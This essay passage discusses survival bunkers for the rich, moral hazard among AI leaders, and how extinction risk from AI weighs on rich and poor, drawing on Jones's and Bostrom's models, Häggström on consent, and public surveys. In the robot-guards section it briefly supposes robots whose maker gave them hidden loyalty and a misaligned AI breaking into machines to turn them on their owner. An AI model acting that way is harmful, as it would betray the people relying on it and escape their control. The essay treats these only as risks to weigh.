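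Guards would be strongly tempted to turn on the family they protect. Suppose a bunker holds enough food to feed 20 people for five years, and eight members of the owner's family live there with 12 guards. If the guards throw the family out, the food lasts them more than eight years instead of five. The courts and police that would normally punish them are gone, and the owner's wealth no longer buys anything they want.

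The men considered locking the food with combinations only they knew and making the guards wear disciplinary collars. Either might make matters worse, because a guard could force an owner to reveal the combination, and collars would give the guards an even stronger reason to get rid of the person controlling them. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards as friends now, but the men rolled their eyes at the idea.

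Guards may leave to look after their families unless the bunker takes them in too. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, roughly one in seven of the city's police officers left their posts without permission, some to look after relatives. If each of the 12 guards brought three relatives, the bunker would have to feed 56 people, and the food would last less than two years. Officeholders may also refuse shelter that excludes their families. In the 1950s, American officials gave Earl Warren, the chief justice, a pass to a government bunker but had none for his wife, and by one account he handed it back.

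Armed robots, which Rushkoff's hosts also considered, would remove much of this problem. They don't eat, so the same stores would feed the family alone for more than 12 years. Unlike human guards, they have no relatives elsewhere and would not try to take over. JC Cole, who builds fortified farms for millionaires, told Rushkoff that he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby at the end of the drive, asking for food. A human guard might let her in out of pity, but a robot would follow its owner's instructions.

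The owner would still depend on other people's work, because robots need electricity, parts and repairs. He would also have to trust the company that wrote their software, which could have given them the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson fears in a robot army. Attackers might have robots of their own. If the disaster was a misaligned AI that could break into other machines, it could turn the robots against him. Robots would help an owner most in a long collapse or serious unrest, when people outside are hungry and badly armed.

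### Refuges meant to save humanity

A few researchers have studied refuges meant instead to ensure that some people survive and can rebuild. In 2015 the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed that governments build self-sufficient underground refuges and keep people in them at all times. He reasoned that nobody can foresee every disaster, and people already inside a refuge need no warning. A private bunker usually stands empty, so its owner needs enough warning to travel there.

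Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford, was more sceptical in a paper published the same year. He argued that special refuges would make little difference in most disasters, because either so many people would survive elsewhere that humanity would not need the refuges, or the refuges would fail too. Submarine crews, government bunkers and remote peoples already provide some of the same protection. This objection doesn't apply to a billionaire who wants to save his own family, since the survival of a village in the Amazon would not protect them.

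In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, public health researchers in New Zealand, ranked island countries as refuges by how well they could survive an extreme pandemic and help to rebuild afterwards, using factors such as population, location, food and energy. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. In later work on nuclear winter they added the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, which are much poorer but could probably still feed their people. An island of five million has surgeons, farmers and engineers, and its government can close the border to protect everyone. But it would still need imported fuel, medicines and machine parts, so Boyd and Wilson want governments to prepare in advance.

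Charitable foundations linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX considered buying the Pacific island state of Nauru and building shelters there for a disaster that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity, according to court filings described by The Korea Daily. They never carried out the plan. Nauru would have been a poor long-term refuge because it covers only 21 square kilometres and imports nearly all its food. It was also unclear what would happen to the roughly 12,000 people who already lived there.

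### Whether escape plans make AI leaders careless

虎嗅网 accuses Altman and others of asking the public to accept the risks of AI while preparing a way out for themselves. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Altman had argued that society would have to tolerate some bad things, such as hacking and scams, in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Critics often go further and claim that people with a bunker will take bigger risks.

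When people take less care because they are protected from the consequences, economists call it moral hazard. Ordinary insurance does not always have this effect. Someone who insures a house against fire does not usually start leaving candles burning, because the policy would not replace family photographs or save anyone's life.

Suppose an executive would gain 8 units from releasing a model that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which she would lose 100 units. Her expected loss is 10, so she holds the model back. A refuge that would fully protect her in one in ten such catastrophes lowers the expected loss to 9, and she still holds it back. If she thinks the refuge would protect her in half of them, the expected loss falls to 5 and she releases the model. Moral hazard therefore depends on whether she believes her refuge would work against the disasters her own company might cause.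 Her calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses, which distorts her decision much more than the refuge does and happens whether or not she owns one.

Altman seems not to believe that a bunker would protect him from a hostile AI. When a Wall Street Journal reporter asked him in 2023 about having one, he answered that no such preparation would help if AGI went wrong, though he has good reason to say in public that he could not escape. The supplies he listed in 2016 also suit a pandemic or a nuclear war better than a hostile AI. Potassium iodide, for instance, only protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.

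Nobody has compared the decisions of AI leaders who own refuges with those of leaders who don't, so there is little evidence about whether refuges change their behaviour. In an interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman said that society should accept limited, understandable harms but not even one devastating catastrophe. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal alignment check. That is some evidence against carelessness, though a company might hold back a faulty model just to avoid lawsuits. Sutskever, who talked of a bunker, later left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

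People who buy protection may be more careful than others. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found in 2006 that Americans who took more care of their health were more likely to have insurance for nursing-home care and less likely to need that care. A bunker might likewise be a sign that its owner takes the danger seriously. Competition is a simpler explanation for risky decisions. 虎嗅网 itself complains that Anthropic weakened a promise to pause unsafe training by making it depend on what rivals did, which a company could do whether or not its leaders had bunkers.

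Owning a refuge is weak evidence that a billionaire expects a catastrophe, because it costs him so little relative to his wealth. Wired estimated the cost of Zuckerberg's estate, most of which is above ground, at $270 million, which is less than 0.2% of a $200 billion fortune. For a family with $500,000, the same share would be under $700, about the price of a small generator.

Max Levchin, another co-founder of PayPal, has a different objection. He told Osnos that when people describe their plans for the apocalypse, he asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. He thinks they should spend the money on easing the social tensions they fear. Cole's offer to investors follows similar reasoning. For $3 million, they would get a place on a guarded farm and a stake in a network of local farms meant to make food shortages less likely. When Rushkoff wrote about him in 2022, nobody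 had invested.

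## Does extinction threaten everyone equally?

Extinction would kill billionaires and street vendors alike. A billionaire could buy a refuge, but it would not save them.

Preventing extinction is an almost perfect public good because nobody can be excluded from the benefit. A billionaire who pays for research that stops an AI from killing everyone also saves everyone else, whether or not he cares about them. By contrast, a company can sell a vaccine to the highest bidder, and a wall protects only the people behind it.

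A shared interest in avoiding extinction does not guarantee that anyone will pay to prevent it. Economists infer from Americans' choices about risk that they value their own lives at around $10 million each. At that value, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. But one person's $10,000 would hardly change the risk, so everyone has a reason to let others pay.

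Extinction would kill everyone, but people may still differ in how many years they would lose, how much they would suffer first, what they stood to gain from the risk, and whether they had any say in taking it.

### Years lost, and suffering on the way

Young people would lose the most years of life to extinction. A ten-year-old in a rich country would lose more than 70 years, while an 80-year-old would lose about nine. Among people of the same age, the rich would lose more than the poor because they tend to live longer. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that 40-year-old men in the richest 1% of Americans could expect to live almost 15 years longer than those in the poorest 1%. But billionaires tend to be in their sixties, so most of them have fewer years to lose than a typical young adult.

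Life expectancy at birth overstates the difference between rich and poor countries in how many years people would lose to extinction. Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is considerably smaller when measured by the remaining years of people now alive, because poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom thinks some gap remains, but it may reverse for some pairs of countries. A Japanese person of the median age (about 49) can expect fewer than 40 more years, while a Nigerian of the median age (about 18) can probably expect more than 40.

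Extinction could also take years, with some people dying before others. If several engineered diseases spread at once, a family that had to go out for food would probably die before a family in a stocked underground shelter, which might survive three years longer. If industry run by AI slowly overheated the planet, people who could pay for cooling and imported food would last longest.

At the start of a slow disaster, nobody could be sure it would end in extinction. It might stop after killing a third of humanity, and the dead would then be disproportionately people without shelter or savings. The argument that extinction threatens everyone equally is therefore stronger for a sudden extinction than for a slow one.

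### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model everyone has the same consumption, c, and faces the same risk. Using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. Death has a value of 0. It is best to keep using the AI until

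u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

Here u(c) is well-being and u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000.

Suppose AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, below the threshold of 6, and the best choice is to stop immediately. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up".

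A single gamble shows more easily how rich and poor might differ. Let u(c) = 5 + ln c, with c = 1 standing for $40,000 a year. These numbers are invented too. AI kills everyone with probability p and otherwise makes everyone's consumption ten times as large. A person gains from the gamble, on average, if

(1 − p) × u(10c) > u(c), or p < 1 − u(c)/u(10c).

The largest acceptable risk is about 32% (1 − 5/7.30) at $40,000 a year and about 46% (1 − 2.70/5) at $4,000. The poorer person accepts a bigger risk because she has less to lose and the tenfold rise improves her life by a larger proportion. Jones likewise expects people in the poorest countries, and poor Americans, to be more willing to gamble than the rich.

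The result depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, and a higher γ means that extra money matters less to someone who is already comfortable. If γ is 2 and life at $40,000 is still worth 5, the formula becomes u(c) = 6 − 1/c. Well-being can then never exceed 6, so even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above 17% for someone on $40,000.

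| Yearly consumption | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 46% | No sensible answer | No sensible answer |
| $20,000 | 35% | 31% | 36% |
| $40,000 | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| $400,000 | 24% | 1.5% | 0.09% |

The formulas with higher curvature give no sensible answer at $4,000 a year because they assign a negative value to life at that level, implying that a person that poor would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living, so a formula fitted to American choices is a bad guide to theirs.

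In Jones's fuller model, the acceptable one-off risk for 10% growth falls from 35% with nearly logarithmic utility to 4.9% with γ = 2. But if AI also halved the death rate, the 4.9% would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

The prospect of a much longer life weakens the argument that powerful people will be careful with AI because they would die too. A 70-year-old billionaire has little use for ten times as much money, but he might accept a large risk for another century of life, which he can't currently buy. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity should. One reason is that an old man's chance of dying in a given year is probably far higher than humanity's chance of dying out from causes other than AI.

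### If only some people get the gains

The calculation so far has used a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption. Someone who gets none of that gain has the same well-being before and after, so the largest risk acceptable to them is 0.

Suppose a person on $400,000 becomes ten times as rich while a person on $4,000 gets a 10% rise. With logarithmic utility, the first would accept up to a 24% risk of being killed in exchange, and the second only 3.4%. At a 10% risk, the gamble is good for the rich person and bad for the poor one, although both are equally likely to be killed. The poor person would accept as much risk as the rich one only if her consumption more than doubled.

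The assumption that everyone would share the gains therefore matters more than the assumption that everyone would die. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, all the extra output goes to owners of capital. If that happened worldwide, workers would share the risk of extinction for almost no gain, which would reverse Jones's conclusion about who wants to take that risk.

Jones also treats a disaster that kills 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. But in the disaster, that 10% is only an average, and it might kill 15% of the poor and 2% of the rich. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject the equivalence. Concern for future generations is another reason to reject it, since survivors could have children.

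### Bostrom on the old, the ill and the poor

Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work drew much attention to extinction risk, asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

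His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live. They would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%.

If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

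Launching later allows time to make the AI safer, but people die while they wait. Bostrom's formula for the delay that gives the longest average life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching now, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. He applies it to the average person, but it also shows how far the interests of individuals diverge. Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year:

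| Years a person has left | Largest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Best delay if success brings a 1,400-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | None |
| 40 | 33% | 8 months |
| 70 | 22% | 5 years |

Bostrom adds discounting, risk aversion and safety tests to the analysis. Most versions favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

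Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and some of them may not live to see a later one. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore want superintelligence sooner than someone who weighs everyone equally. An opposing view is that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because old age seems less worth having mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which medicine developed with superintelligence is supposed to cure.

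The argument about the poor holds only if they get the medicine. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country and the people who build the AI might gain more than others, but he leaves that question out of the paper. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached rich countries in 1996, yet by 2003 only about 2% of the Africans who needed treatment were getting it. If rejuvenation reached poor countries 20 years after rich ones, the poor people with the strongest reason to hurry would be the least likely to benefit. On Bostrom's assumption of a constant yearly death rate, an ill person with a life expectancy of ten years would have a 14% chance (e⁻²) of surviving the delay.

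Superintelligence might also make medicine cheap enough to spread much faster than HIV drugs did. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett argues more broadly for speeding up AI for the sake of people alive today. His argument would also be strong for the poor if they could count on sharing the benefits.

Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment takes a much darker view of advanced AI, objected that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a social planner makes the decision instead of the patient. He wrote in the comments on LessWrong's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people may want their children to have happy lives, or want the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out those wishes. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one moral view, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that politics in practice is even narrower,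 since voters care relatively little about people alive today in other countries.

Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's calculation omits outcomes worse than death. Powerful people might align AI to themselves and permanently dominate everyone else. Someone replied that nobody would need servants once machines did everything better, and the commenter answered that rulers might still enjoy dominating people. If this outcome is possible, the gamble on AI is worse for people without power, even if everyone faces the same chance of extinction.

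### A say in taking the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Most people live in poorer countries, so that majority would have to include many of them. At present, a few executives and officials, mostly in the United States and China, make the decision.

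In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström accepts that giving each of eight billion people a veto would amount to a ban on any project with worldwide effects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He also warns against setting an acceptable risk for each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. But if companies took that risk with every release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

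Models of the decision often leave out most of the people at risk. Jones's model has a single planner who weighs everyone equally, and *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* describes the assumption that society can decide collectively as "a big if". By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when a self-interested state would pause in response to a rival, given the risk of catastrophe and the gap between the two states' capabilities. Malawi has no part in such a decision because it has no superintelligence project to pause.

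Some critics therefore distrust talk of a danger to "humanity". Saying that "we" are racing towards superintelligence seems to give a farmer in Malawi a share of the responsibility with the head of an AI company. A government could also use the language of human survival to justify keeping powerful AI to itself. Within medical ethics, *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) questions the focus on existential risk.

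But the size of a risk does not depend on who describes it, and people who had no say in a risk have a stronger claim to protection from it. Regulators already apply this principle to radiation. International guidelines allow nuclear workers an average of 20 millisieverts a year but members of the public only 1, partly because workers chose the job and are paid for it. By the same reasoning, the farmer's lack of a vote is a reason to accept less risk of extinction than AI executives might accept for themselves.

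The critics are right that somebody must still choose how to reduce the risk. If rich countries agreed to a moratorium, they might protect the farmer's life but delay medicine she would have wanted, and she would have no say in that either.

### What surveys show

The clearest evidence about extinction comes from the United States. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares the views of 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers. The voters thought existential risks more likely and wanted slower development. The survey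 can't show whether the researchers know better or play down risks that their own work creates.

International polls ask about AI's dangers more generally, and they show no simple split between rich and poor countries. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Generation Z, people born from about 1997, who call the dangers of AI "very serious":

| Country | Share |
|---|---|
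| India | 40% |
| United States | 40% |
| South Africa | 39% |
| Kenya | 34% |
| Nigeria | 28% |
| Germany | 24% |
| Brazil | 23% |
| South Korea | 21% |
| Vietnam | 19% |

People in poorer countries also have high hopes for AI. In a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to the South African technology site Stuff. But in India, nervousness about AI rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed, while excitement rose only 2 points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

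Differences in familiarity with AI complicate these comparisons. In Pew's 25-country survey, 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya, IT-Online reports. Pew also found that older and less educated adults were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Bostrom's argument might suggest the opposite for older people, though he expects stated preferences to differ from self-interest. People may doubt that the medicine will work or worry about their grandchildren.

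To test Jones's prediction that the poor would accept a higher risk of extinction for a much richer world, researchers would have to ask people at different incomes how much risk they would accept and whether they expected to get any of the riches. They can't infer either answer from general concern of this kind.
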